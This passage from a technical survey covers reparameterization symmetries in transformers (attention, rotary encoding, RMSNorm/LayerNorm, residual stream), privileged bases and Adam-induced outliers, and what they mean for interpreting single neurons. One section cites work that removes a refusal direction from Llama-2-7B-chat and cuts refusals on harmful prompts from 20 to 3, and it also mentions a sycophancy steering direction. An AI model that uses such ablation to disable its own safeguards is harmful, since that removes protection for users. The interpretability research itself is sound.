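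A network can increase usable information as it computes, but it can't increase mutual information. Let the input be two random bits $(a,b)$, and let $Y$ be 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. The input determines $Y$, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But the best linear classifier, which turns a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ into a probability, assigns $Y=1$ a probability of 50% for every input, so the linearly usable information is 0. If a layer replaces $(a,b)$ with $(a,Y)$, the four inputs still have different hidden states, so the mutual information is still 1 bit. The linearly usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit because the classifier can read $Y$ from the second coordinate. So it again makes sense to ask at which layer a property becomes available, provided the researcher specifies which predictors can be used.

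The choice of predictors also determines which changes of coordinates the measure survives. As with probes, the counterpart of a predictor $f$ after a change $g$ is $f\circ g^{-1}$. If taking counterparts turns the set $\mathcal V$ into itself, the best loss stays the same and so does the usable information. This gives a direct correspondence:

| Predictors the observer may use | Changes that leave usable information unchanged |
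|---|---|
| All | All reversible maps |
| Linear readouts with an added constant | Affine maps |
| Linear readouts with a limit on the length of the weight vector | Orthogonal maps |
| Linear readouts from at most $k$ neurons | Permutations and rescalings of single neurons |

The last three rows list changes that are guaranteed to leave the value unchanged. Other changes may happen to do so for a particular dataset.

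Restricting the predictors also makes the quantity easier to estimate. Goldfeld and colleagues calculate that, for their noisy networks, guaranteeing an error of about 10% of the range they plot would take four billion samples. They used four million, after checking that more made no difference. For usable information, Xu and colleagues prove error bounds that shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples when the set of predictors is simple, such as linear predictors with bounded weights.

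The answer now depends on the observer's abilities, which a critic could object to. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) accepts this dependence. Hidden states that encode a property in a highly nonlinear way can have high total information about it but low usable information. Which of the two matters depends on the next predictor, which in a network is the next layer. If that layer starts by multiplying the hidden state by a weight matrix, linear readouts are a natural choice for $\mathcal V$, and any invertible linear map that can be absorbed into the matrix leaves the measure unchanged.

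## Which changes of coordinates a transformer allows

A transformer keeps a vector of $d$ numbers, called the residual stream, for each token in the prompt. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, alternate with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Each layer takes the stream as input, usually rescaled by a normalization step, and adds its output to the stream. After the last layer, a readout matrix converts the stream into logits, which are scores for the possible next tokens.

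The weights around each of these steps can absorb some changes of coordinates, but how many they can absorb depends on where one reads the activations. The table lists the changes that leave every output the same, and the derivations follow.

| Activations | Changes the weights can absorb |
|---|---|
| Queries and keys in an attention head | Any invertible matrix on the queries, with its transposed inverse on the keys |
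| Queries and keys with rotary position encoding | A separate rotation and rescaling of each coordinate pair |
| Values in an attention head | Any invertible matrix |
| Hidden units, ReLU | Permutations and positive rescaling of each unit |
| Hidden units, GELU | Permutations |
| Hidden units, gated layer | Permutations and nonzero rescaling of each unit |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm | Signed permutations, or all orthogonal maps after absorbing the gains |
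| Residual stream, LayerNorm | Permutations and one global sign flip, or all orthogonal maps that fix the all-ones vector after absorbing the gains |

### Attention heads

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head multiplies the residual stream by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each with $d_h$ numbers (64 in GPT-2). The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score. The softmax function turns a token's scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head uses these weights to average the values. The head then multiplies this average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

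Suppose we multiply the query matrix $W_Q$ by an invertible matrix $\Lambda$ and the key matrix $W_K$ by its transposed inverse. For two tokens with vectors $x$ and $y$, the score becomes

$$(\Lambda W_Qx)^\top(\Lambda^{-\top}W_Ky)=x^\top W_Q^\top\Lambda^\top\Lambda^{-\top}W_Ky=x^\top W_Q^\top W_Ky,$$

which is the original score. Queries change the way hidden states do and keys change the way readouts do. The softmax receives the same scores as before, so its nonlinearity causes no trouble.

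Values have the same freedom. If $W_V$ becomes $NW_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$ becomes $W_ON^{-1}$, every value is multiplied by $N$, so their weighted average is too, and the new output matrix cancels this factor. The head's behavior therefore depends on its four matrices only through $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_OW_V$. The first product determines which positions the head attends to, and the second determines what it copies from them.

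*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2024) proves that the only further freedom in an attention layer is the order of its heads. Their theorem assumes that heads are no wider than the residual stream, that each product has the highest rank the head's width allows, and that no two heads in a layer have the same query-key product. Randomly initialized weights meet these conditions with probability one.

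The proof takes two attention layers that compute the same function and subtracts one from the other. The result is an attention layer with twice as many heads that returns zero for every input. Tran, Vo and colleagues show that if the heads of such a layer all have different query-key products, every value-output product must be zero. The rank condition rules out zero value-output products, so each head in one original layer must have the same query-key product as a head in the other. The value-output products of these matched heads must cancel in the subtraction, so they are equal too. Two full-rank factorizations of the same matrix differ only by an invertible matrix and its inverse inserted between the factors.

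The condition that query-key products differ is necessary because two heads with the same product attend to the same tokens with the same weights. Only the sum of their value-output products then affects the layer's output, so one could move part of one head's output to the other without changing that sum. Two ReLU neurons with identical incoming weights allow the same kind of change.

### Rotary position encoding

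Attention ignores word order, so transformers need some way to represent positions. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) compares two. Sinusoidal encoding only adds a fixed vector for each position to the input before attention, so it doesn't affect which changes of coordinates are allowed inside the heads. Rotary encoding, which Llama and many other recent models use, allows fewer changes.

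Rotary encoding divides the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score between a query at position $t$ and a key at position $s$ becomes $x^\top W_Q^\top R(s-t)W_Ky$, where $R(s-t)$ rotates each pair by the angle for the distance $s-t$. Since $R(s-t)$ now sits between $\Lambda^\top$ and $\Lambda^{-\top}$, they cancel only if $\Lambda$ commutes with $R(s-t)$ at every distance. Because each pair rotates at a different speed, the only matrices that commute with all these rotations are those that rotate and rescale each pair separately.

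Rotary encoding leaves $d_h$ free numbers per head in the choice of query-key coordinates, instead of $d_h^2$. For a head of width 128, that is 128 instead of 16,384. Values don't pass through the rotation, so their coordinates keep all $d_h^2$. Tran, Bui and colleagues see the smaller redundancy as a theoretical reason for rotary encoding's popularity, since the same number of parameters can express more distinct functions. This does not show that training finds better functions.

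Even the smaller freedom can change the angles between keys. For example, in a head with two pairs of coordinates, the keys $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(1,0,-1,0)$ have cosine 0. Multiplying the first pair of every key by 3 and dividing the first pair of every query by 3 leaves all the scores the same, but the keys become $(3,0,1,0)$ and $(3,0,-1,0)$, which have cosine 0.8.

Yao and colleagues apply this argument to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the cosine similarity between them. Two sets of weights that compute the same function can lead KeyDiff to discard different tokens. They don't dispute that the method works in practice, only that the geometry of the keys explains the model's computation. In place of cosine similarity, they suggest the distance

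$$d(k_1,k_2)^2=(k_1-k_2)^\top\,\mathbb E[qq^\top]\,(k_1-k_2),$$

where the average runs over the queries $q$ that actually occur. This is the mean squared change in the score when one key replaces the other. A change of coordinates affects the queries and keys in opposite ways, so the distance stays the same. The argument for it is purely mathematical, and Yao and colleagues do not test whether it would choose better tokens to discard.

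### Feed-forward layers

A plain feed-forward layer multiplies the normalized stream by one matrix, applies an activation function to each hidden unit, and multiplies by a second matrix. With ReLU, the allowed changes of coordinates for the hidden units are permutations and positive rescaling, as Godfrey and colleagues found. With GELU, only permutations are allowed, because doubling GELU's input does not double its output.

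Llama, Qwen and other recent models use gated layers, which compute

$$W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. Each hidden unit is the product of a gate, which passes through the activation function $\sigma$, and a linear term. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, points out that the linear term can be rescaled by any nonzero factor, including a negative one, if the output weights are adjusted to compensate. For example, multiplying one row of $W_{\text{up}}$ by $-2$ and the matching column of $W_{\text{down}}$ by $-1/2$ leaves the layer's output unchanged. A researcher who describes a gated unit as "strongly positive" on some topic is therefore relying on a sign and a size that the layer's function doesn't determine.

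Changing the coordinates of the residual stream does not affect the hidden units, because the layer's first matrices undo the change before the activation function and each unit receives the same input. Any allowed change of coordinates in the residual stream can therefore be combined with any allowed change in the hidden units.

### Why the residual stream has one coordinate system

In a plain chain of layers, each hidden state can have its own change of coordinates. A transformer instead computes $x_{i+1}=x_i+f_i(x_i)$, where $f_i$ is the update from layer $i$. The copy of $x_i$ that bypasses the layer travels along what engineers call a skip connection. If $x'_i=D_ix_i$ at every layer, the rewritten step is

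$$x'_{i+1}=D_{i+1}D_i^{-1}x'_i+D_{i+1}f_i(D_i^{-1}x'_i).$$

The matrices at the start and end of $f_i$ can absorb $D_i^{-1}$ and $D_{i+1}$. The skip connection has no weights and only copies its input, so it cannot absorb $D_{i+1}D_i^{-1}$. The rewritten network is therefore a standard transformer only if this product is the identity, which means that all the $D_i$ must be equal, from the token embeddings to the final readout.

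van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, derives this constraint and shows how to remove it. If one adds a matrix to each skip connection, that matrix can become $D_{i+1}D_i^{-1}$, and every layer is free to use its own coordinates. When the added matrices are rotations, they bring exactly as many new parameters as new freedoms, so the number of distinct functions does not grow. van Nierop concludes that the standard architecture has already fixed part of its gauge by leaving these matrices out.

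This matters when researchers find a direction at one layer and use it at another. Yao and colleagues warn that two layers with the same number of coordinates may still transform differently. In the residual stream of a standard transformer, however, the skip connections ensure that any change of coordinates that folds into the weights acts on both layers in the same way. Adding matrices to the skip connections would let the layers transform differently. Even if layers share a coordinate system, later layers may use a direction for a different purpose than earlier ones, and only an experiment can determine whether they do.

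### What normalization permits

Without normalization, the shared matrix $D$ could be any invertible matrix. RMSNorm, the usual choice in recent language models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)=\Gamma\,\frac{h}{\mathrm{rms}(h)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix of gains (implementations also add a tiny constant to avoid division by zero). An orthogonal map keeps the length of every vector, so it leaves $\mathrm{rms}(h)$ alone. A stretch along one axis would change it by a different factor for different vectors, and no fixed weights could correct for that.

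The gains restrict the choice further. Suppose an orthogonal map $G$ changes the stream, and the normalized vector is to change by the same $G$. The new gains $\Gamma'$ must then satisfy $\Gamma'G=G\Gamma$, so $\Gamma'=G\Gamma G^{-1}$. The architecture stores one gain per coordinate, so this matrix has to be diagonal. With gains 1 and 2 and a rotation by 45 degrees, it is

$$G\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}G^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&-0.5\\-0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix},$$

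which no list of gains can represent. If the gains tell all the coordinates apart, only signed permutations work. The gains move along with their coordinates but keep their signs, because the activations already carry the flip.

Two coordinates can still rotate into each other if their gains are equal in every normalization layer. Sweeney looked for such pairs in the stored weights of five public models from the Llama, SmolLM2 and TinyLlama families. Individual layers had equal gains among as many as 345 coordinates, but no pair had equal gains in every normalization layer of a model.

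LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and BERT use, subtracts the mean of the coordinates before rescaling them. This rules out most sign flips, because flipping a sign before the subtraction generally gives a different result from flipping it afterwards. For example, subtracting the mean from $(1,2,3)$ gives $(-1,0,1)$, and flipping the last sign then gives $(-1,0,-1)$. Flipping the last sign first gives $(1,2,-3)$, which has mean 0, so the subtraction leaves it unchanged. Permutations are still allowed because they keep the mean. Flipping every sign at once is also allowed if LayerNorm's added constants are negated, because the mean changes sign along with the coordinates.

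Sweeney's theorem combines these results with the rewriting rules for the other parts of the network. A transformer with LayerNorm allows permutations of the residual stream and one global sign flip. A transformer with RMSNorm allows every signed permutation, and if the gains distinguish all pairs of coordinates, no larger group of orthogonal maps keeps the gains in place. Doubling the whole stream also has almost no effect in many models, because RMSNorm divides the factor out, but the theorem does not cover doubling because it is not an orthogonal map.

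Sweeney checked the rewriting rules on seven models by applying random allowed changes and comparing logits on five short prompts, or five random images for the vision model. The largest difference in any logit was 0.000128, in Llama-2-7B-chat, which is about what rounding error would produce. As a control, he flipped signs independently in GPT-2, a LayerNorm model outside the seven, and this changed a logit by 105.8. These checks do not test whether larger groups fail for RMSNorm, so that part of the theorem rests on the algebra of the gains.

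A trained adapter can stop working if its conversion to new coordinates ignores sign changes. Sweeney trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of weight updates, to classify the sentiment of sentences with Qwen2.5-1.5B, then rewrote the base model with a random signed permutation. The adapter's accuracy was 94.5% in the original model and 94.4% in the rewritten one after a correct conversion. When the conversion reordered the coordinates correctly but ignored the signs, accuracy fell to 52.3%, about the same as with no adapter.

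### Absorbing the gains

A weight matrix $W$ usually follows RMSNorm, so the network computes $W\Gamma h/\mathrm{rms}(h)$. One can multiply $W$ by $\Gamma$ once, store the result as the new weight matrix, and set every gain to 1. This leaves the outputs unchanged and removes the obstacle to rotation, since $G\,I\,G^{-1}=I$ for every orthogonal $G$. Sweeney notes that two methods for making language models more efficient rely on this step. SliceGPT rotates the stream to delete rows and columns of the weight matrices, and QuaRot rotates it so that the model can run with 4-bit numbers. For LayerNorm, the same step allows every orthogonal map that leaves the all-ones vector fixed, because such maps preserve the mean. van Nierop leaves the gains out of his derivation and arrives at the rotations in this group.

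The rotated model is still an ordinary transformer that someone could have trained, with gains equal to 1. So the signed permutations are only those residual-stream changes that fold into the weights and also keep the gains as separate numbers attached to the same coordinates. Sweeney makes the same distinction and says that his theorem does not describe every way two sets of weights can compute the same function.

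Which group to use depends on the purpose. Someone moving a list of coordinates from one model to a rewritten copy needs signed permutations, because a general rotation would mix the coordinates together. Under Yao and colleagues' rule, someone making a claim about what the model computes should check it against every function-preserving change the architecture permits, which here includes rotations. A claim about the angle between two directions in the residual stream can pass this test, but a claim that one coordinate of the stream has a special role cannot pass without evidence about training.

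Normalization gains cannot always be absorbed into the weights that follow. Some models use the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits. The final gains affect only the logits, so absorbing them would require two different matrices, which the original architecture does not allow. In models such as BERT, which normalize after adding the update, the gains also scale the vector that continues along the skip connection, so the next layer's weights alone cannot absorb them.

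### Working with invariant products

van Nierop counts how many parameters the continuous freedoms make redundant. With $n$ attention heads in the whole network, the formula is

$$2nd_h^2+\tfrac12(d-1)(d-2).$$

The first term counts an invertible matrix for the queries and keys of each head and another for its values. The second counts rotations of the residual stream. For GPT-2, with 144 heads of width 64 and a stream of width 768, this gives 1,473,409 redundant parameters, or 1.3% of the total. For the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, it gives 201 million, or 0.3%. But LLaMA uses rotary encoding, so the formula overstates the freedom of its queries and keys. Replacing $d_h^2$ by $d_h$ for the query-key matrices lowers the count to about 118 million. Although the redundancy is a small fraction of the parameters in both models, it is enough to make many measurements on queries, keys and values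 arbitrary.

François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, propose to remove the redundancy by computing with quantities that stay the same under the allowed changes of coordinates. For attention heads, these are the products $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_OW_V$. For hidden states, they suggest the table of dot products between all the tokens' vectors, which stays the same under any rotation of the residual stream. They also describe training methods whose updates never move along the redundant directions. Because they multiply queries and keys by the same matrix, they consider only rotations there. Using the transposed inverse for the keys, as above, allows any invertible matrix and still leaves $W_Q^\top W_K$ unchanged.

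François and Ravera present a framework without benchmarks and do not claim that it makes training faster or better. They also caution that practical transformers have less continuous symmetry than their idealized ones because of normalization, biases and activation functions, so they expect reductions in real models to be approximate or partial. This caution applies mainly to the residual stream. The freedom to change the coordinates of values is exact in a full model, because the change cancels before anything leaves the head. The same freedom for queries and keys is also exact once one accounts for rotary encoding.

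Computing with the products can also take more memory and computation. In GPT-2, one head's query and key matrices hold 98,304 numbers in total, while their product, written out in full, holds 589,824. This hardly matters for interpretability, because a researcher can leave the model as it is and calculate the products afterwards. With rotary encoding, each distance $\tau$ between tokens has its own product $W_Q^\top R(\tau)W_K$.

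The products still depend on coordinates because their rows and columns refer to the axes of the residual stream, so rotating the stream changes their entries. Rotation preserves their singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches space in different directions, but only if the products include the gains. In a model with RMSNorm, the matrix that determines the scores is $\Gamma W_Q^\top W_K\Gamma$, and two models that compute the same function can divide it differently between gains and weights. Leaving out the gains could therefore give different singular values for the two models.

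## Reading meaning into single neurons

The simplest way to interpret a network is to look at one neuron at a time. A researcher collects the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, labels the neuron, and perhaps deletes it to see which outputs change. In an example Sweeney cites, Dai and colleagues traced the association between Ireland and Dublin in the language model BERT to two hidden units, 2141 in layer 9 and 1122 in layer 10.

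Interpreting single neurons depends on the choice of coordinates more than most methods do. A permutation gives the neuron a new number, a rescaling changes how strongly it seems to respond, and a rotation replaces it with a mixture of many neurons. Whether this counts against the method depends on whether the neurons' axes form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture or the training treats them differently from other directions.

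### Two experiments with opposite results

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single neurons with random directions in a network trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet, an image classifier. If $\phi(x)$ is the hidden state for image $x$, the activation of neuron $i$ is the dot product of $\phi(x)$ with the axis $e_i$. They ranked held-out images by this activation, and again by the dot product of $\phi(x)$ with a random vector $v$, and looked at the top images in each list. One neuron's top digits shared a diagonal stroke, and one random direction's top digits shared a loop at the lower left. The random directions looked as meaningful as the neurons, so they concluded that the space as a whole contains the meaning and that its axes are no better than random directions. They judged the images by eye, without a quantitative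 measure.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the visual judgment with a score. They assembled images labelled for 1,197 visual concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they selected the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They then divided the area these regions shared with a concept's labelled regions by the total area the two covered together. A neuron counted as a detector for the concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04, and a layer's score was the number of different concepts its neurons detected.

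They applied this to the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places. After a random rotation of the layer, the number of detected concepts fell by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. A rotation is reversible, so the layer lost no information. A longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop for two networks.

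Both results can hold because the top few images reveal less about a direction than a larger sample does. Suppose one neuron responds to dogs and another to cars, no image contains both, and each neuron's activation is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the images of its object. Along the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$, a dog image scores at most 0.8 and a car image at most 0.6, so every image that scores above 0.6 contains a dog. Someone who looks only at the top images will call this a dog direction. But if there are equally many dog and car images, 44% of the images that score above 0.3 contain cars, whereas every image that activates the dog neuron contains a dog.

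The two experiments also used different standards of meaning. A viewer can notice any shared property, such as a rounded stroke, while Bau and colleagues counted only concepts on their list. Neither experiment tested whether these differences explain the disagreement. The count is better evidence for the claim that neurons are special, because people can find a common theme in almost any small set of similar images. But Bau and colleagues compared the neurons only with random rotations, so some other basis might have matched the concepts even better.

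### What can single out an axis

The activation function is the clearest reason that features might align with individual neurons. Suppose a layer has to replace the negative values of two quantities $a$ and $b$ with zero, and that $a=-1$ and $b=2$. If each quantity has its own neuron, a ReLU returns the correct values, 0 and 2. If the quantities are first rotated by 45 degrees, the neurons receive $(a+b)/\sqrt2\approx0.71$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2\approx-2.12$. The ReLU keeps the first number and replaces the second with zero, and rotating back gives 0.5 for both quantities. The layer can treat $a$ and $b$ separately only if they lie along the neurons' axes, so training can favor that alignment.

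This argument applies to AlexNet's convolutional layers and the hidden units in a transformer's feed-forward layers, but not to the residual stream, because no activation function acts directly on the stream's coordinates. Normalization gains scale each coordinate separately, but one can usually absorb them into the weights that follow.

The optimizer can also treat axes differently. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the coordinates rotates the step and changes nothing else. Adam, long the standard optimizer for language models, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, this moves every weight by the same amount. If the gradient is $(2,1)$, Adam moves along $(1,1)$ (omitting the minus sign that makes the loss go down). In coordinates rotated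 by 45 degrees, the same gradient is about $(2.12,-0.71)$ and Adam moves along $(1,-1)$, which is $(1.41,0)$ in the original coordinates, so the rotation has changed the direction of the step.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) compares optimizers on a model whose weight matrix is a product of two factors. For this model, gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo take the same step in every rotated coordinate system, while the steps of Adam and RMSProp depend on the coordinate system.

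### Outliers in the residual stream

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated Tim Dettmers's finding that in large transformers a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other, which seemed to contradict the symmetry of the stream. If the axes were arbitrary, a strong feature would point in a random direction and contribute only about $1/\sqrt d$ of its size to each of the $d$ coordinates, or about 3% in the 200-million-parameter model they trained, whose stream has 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, however, 20 to 60 coordinates reached values above 6 or below −6, which they counted as outliers.

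To avoid depending on a threshold, they also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest. They computed the kurtosis of each token's vector across its coordinates and averaged over many tokens. The coordinates of a random direction in many dimensions look like draws from a Gaussian, which has kurtosis 3. A vector with a single nonzero coordinate out of 1,280 has kurtosis close to 1,280. The model's kurtosis was far above 3, and a random rotation of the same activations brought it almost exactly to 3. High kurtosis therefore indicates a privileged basis, but a value of 3 doesn't prove that there is none, because features aligned with the basis could have Gaussian values.

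They then tested whether the outliers come from LayerNorm, whose mean subtraction and per-coordinate gains both depend on the axes. They trained a model with a version of RMSNorm that has neither. This model performed as well as the original, and its activations were at least as heavy-tailed, so neither feature is needed to produce the outliers.

Another suggestion was that computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network benefits from keeping large features in their own coordinates. If that were the cause, rotating the stream should hurt performance. Elhage and colleagues rotated the stream in the trained model with the modified RMSNorm, and the loss changed much less than it varies between random seeds. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers, and these models learned as well as the baseline.

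In one of these models, all layers used the same rotation. The model's stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the heavy tails reappeared when the activations were rotated back into the coordinates the layers' weights use. This is expected from the algebra, because the rotation cancels between one layer's output and the next layer's input, so Adam updates nearly the same weights as in the baseline. In the other model, each layer used a different rotation, and the tails were small even in the layers' own coordinates. The outliers thus seem to need many layers whose weights share the same axes.

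Elhage and colleagues suspected that the Adam optimizer, the strongest remaining operation that depends on the axes, caused the outliers, but said they had not proven it. Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested this in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer LM residual stream*. They reproduced the outliers in a 12-million-parameter model trained on short stories with Adam, and found no privileged basis when they used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead.

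SGD differs from Adam in more than its treatment of axes and often trains transformers less well, so this comparison alone could mislead. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) isolates the cause better. Its optimizer, OrthoAdam, rotates the gradients before computing Adam's running averages, so it still adapts its steps, but not along the weights' own axes. The kurtosis fell sharply and the outliers effectively disappeared. *S2D* (2026), which aims to make models easier to store in low precision, cites similar results in which Adam-trained models reached an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) above 100, SGD-trained models stayed much lower, and making Adam less adaptive reduced the outliers.

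These results are strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers, but they do not explain how. In a comment on the 2024 post, Caples writes that SGD favors no direction, aligned or not, and that a random initialization is extremely unlikely to start out aligned. He guesses that a basis created by Adam would persist if training continued with SGD.

Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameter space. However, Elhage and colleagues saw no loss in performance when they gave every layer its own rotation of the residual stream. Adam probably benefits from axes in parameter space other than those of the residual stream, and the residual stream's alignment with privileged axes looks like a side effect rather than something transformers need.

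### What happens when someone renumbers the coordinates

Even a privileged basis does not fix the order of its axes. To test how this affects analyses that report coordinate numbers, Sweeney rewrote each model with its coordinates randomly permuted, flipping signs where the architecture allows it, and repeated the analysis.

One test used the direction in Llama-2-7B-chat that controls whether the model refuses a request. Arditi and colleagues had published this direction, and Sweeney derived it again with their method. The two versions had a cosine of 0.984 at the same layer and token position. In his run, removing the direction the method selected reduced refusals on 20 harmful prompts from 20 to 3. He then listed the direction's ten largest coordinates. After the rewriting, the list contained none of the original coordinate numbers, but all ten agreed once he applied the known map. Arditi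 and colleagues had not published such a list, so the test concerns a way of summarizing their result, not the result itself.

He found the same for a steering direction for sycophancy in TinyLlama, based on work by Rimsky and colleagues. The top-ten lists shared no coordinates on average, while the steering effect changed by less than 0.00003. In four language models, he ranked coordinates by gradient times activation, a score of how much each contributes to an output. The overlap was 0 of 10 before mapping and 10 of 10 after. For the facts in BERT, he permuted the hidden units of the feed-forward layers instead of the residual stream.

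These numbers are what shuffled labels should produce. Two random lists of ten out of TinyLlama's 2,048 coordinates share 0.05 entries on average, the same overlap Sweeney measured for a sentiment direction. The audits confirm that a coordinate's number is an arbitrary label, but they don't show whether the coordinate means anything. Someone who reports "coordinate 17" has to say which set of weights the number refers to. If the model allows sign flips, someone who says the coordinate is high rather than low for some topic also has to specify the weights.

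Sweeney proves that signed permutations are the only orthogonal maps that always turn an edit of a few coordinates into another edit of the same number of coordinates. Under a general rotation, deleting ten coordinates becomes removing a ten-dimensional subspace that involves most of the axes. The edit still has the same effect, but someone looking at single coordinates would not find it.

### Fine-tuned descendants and separate training runs

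Sweeney also compared models that nobody had rewritten. He ran each pair of models on the same text and matched their coordinates one to one to maximize the total absolute correlation. When one model came from further training of the other, most coordinates matched the coordinate with the same number. This was true of 96.2% of coordinates between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version, and of all coordinates between the base and instruction-tuned versions of several other models.

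The pattern is regular enough to show which models share ancestry. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B descends from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5, and all of its coordinates matched the coordinate with the same number in that model. The share was 91.5% for the coding version of Qwen2.5, a sibling of the mathematics version, and only 0.2% for Qwen2-1.5B, which came from an earlier pretraining run.

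A neuron's label can therefore carry over to a fine-tuned model as a first guess, but it needs checking. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version, the median correlation between matched coordinates was only 0.30, so a coordinate can keep its index while its activations change considerably. Keeping the same index is also weak evidence that a coordinate is meaningful, because fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights, and even arbitrary axes would keep their indices if training changed those weights only moderately.

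Separate pretraining runs are a harder test, because any agreement between them must come from the data, the architecture or the training method. Here Sweeney kept only the pairs of coordinates that matched each other, with the same sign, on encyclopedia text, mathematics problems and programming problems alike. This left 28 of 896 coordinates between Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 10 of 2,048 between two TinyLlama runs.

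Ten of the 28 Qwen pairs had opposite signs. Sweeney pushed one coordinate up by eight standard deviations in the first model and its partner down by the same amount in the second. The changes in the logits correlated at 0.185 on average. The correlation was −0.010 when he pushed the partner up instead, and 0.022 with a random coordinate. The few surviving pairs thus have somewhat similar effects on the output as well as similar activations.

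No such correspondence held for the whole stream. For the 1.5-billion-parameter versions, using the best signed permutation to predict one model's activations from the other's was less accurate than predicting the average, with an $R^2$ of −0.72 on new text. An orthogonal map reached 0.15 and a general linear map 0.47. The two models share information but represent it along different directions, so matching neuron to neuron misses most of it.

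Activation matching can also miss real correspondences. In another experiment, Sweeney gave copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B known renumberings and fine-tuned them for 1,500 steps. Directly matching the final models recovered only 60.3% of the known correspondences on average. The two models may therefore share more than the 28 pairs that passed the strict filter.

### How much the axes of the residual stream mean

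Some coordinates are unusually large outliers, but a large coordinate need not represent anything a person would recognize. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested the meaning of the axes in 12 language models. For each coordinate of another model, they found the single most correlated coordinate in the model under study and measured the correlation on new sentences. They then repeated this after random rotations. The result does not depend on the order, scale or sign of the coordinates, so only mixing the axes can change it.

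The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the original axes had the higher correlation in all 12 pairs of models. They also matched human brain responses to sentences slightly better than rotated axes did, and most models showed the same advantage for linguistic features such as grammatical correctness. The researchers left out the first token of each sentence, whose activations were far larger than the others and inflated the results, so extreme values there do not explain the advantage.

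They also searched for the best rotation. On held-out data, it beat the original axes in every model and for every target, by a wide margin except for the brain responses. A single rotation fitted to all 16 linguistic tasks together did about as well as separate ones, so fitting a rotation to each task explains little of the advantage. Another basis therefore has individual axes that fit these features better than the neurons do. Bau and colleagues could not have seen this because they tested only random rotations.

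The advantage of the original axes mostly develops during training. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia language models with different random seeds, at five model sizes. The average gap between original and rotated axes grew from 0.003 at initialization, which was not statistically significant, to 0.014 at the end of training. They suggest, but did not test, that Adam may be responsible here too. Because Adam scales each weight's update separately, a coordinate of the stream might come to receive most of its input from a few feed-forward units and respond to the same things they do.

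People who consider neuron-level findings an artefact of description are right about how neurons are numbered in every part of a network, and largely right about the residual stream. The claim that one of the stream's coordinates has a special role fails Yao and colleagues' rule because it stops holding when the coordinates are rotated, but it can still be true of a particular set of weights and the way they were trained. The evidence for this is real but modest, and a different optimizer might remove much of the alignment with the coordinates without hurting performance.

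The case for reading meaning into single neurons is much stronger inside feed-forward layers. The permutations and rescalings that can be absorbed into the weights only reorder or rescale these neurons, so a researcher can say that a hidden unit responds to a topic without having chosen its axis. But a privileged axis may not have a simple meaning. De Varda and colleagues point out that a unit can carry more information about a feature than a random direction does and still respond to several unrelated things.

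## Angles, probes and steering directions

Interpretability researchers often look for features in language models along directions in hidden-state space instead of in single neurons. Renumbering the neurons doesn't affect a direction. But researchers also measure angles between directions, add probe weights to hidden states, and remove directions by projection, and all three operations need an inner product.

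### How a change of coordinates alters angles

If $h'=Dh$, the dot product of two states becomes

$$u'^\top v'=(Du)^\top(Dv)=u^\top (D^\top D)\,v.$$

The change therefore has the same effect on lengths and angles as keeping the old states and replacing the ordinary dot product with the inner product given by $D^\top D$. The two inner products agree only if $D$ is orthogonal. Every positive definite matrix has the form $D^\top D$, so every inner product comes from some choice of coordinates. For example, let $D$ be the inverse of a matrix whose columns are $d$ linearly independent states. Then $D$ sends those states to the $d$ coordinate axes, so the cosine between any two of them becomes 0.

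Nearest neighbours can change too. The state $(2,1)$ has cosine 0.89 with $(1,0)$ and 0.45 with $(0,1)$. If we multiply the second coordinate by 4, the three states become $(2,4)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,4)$, and the two cosines swap.

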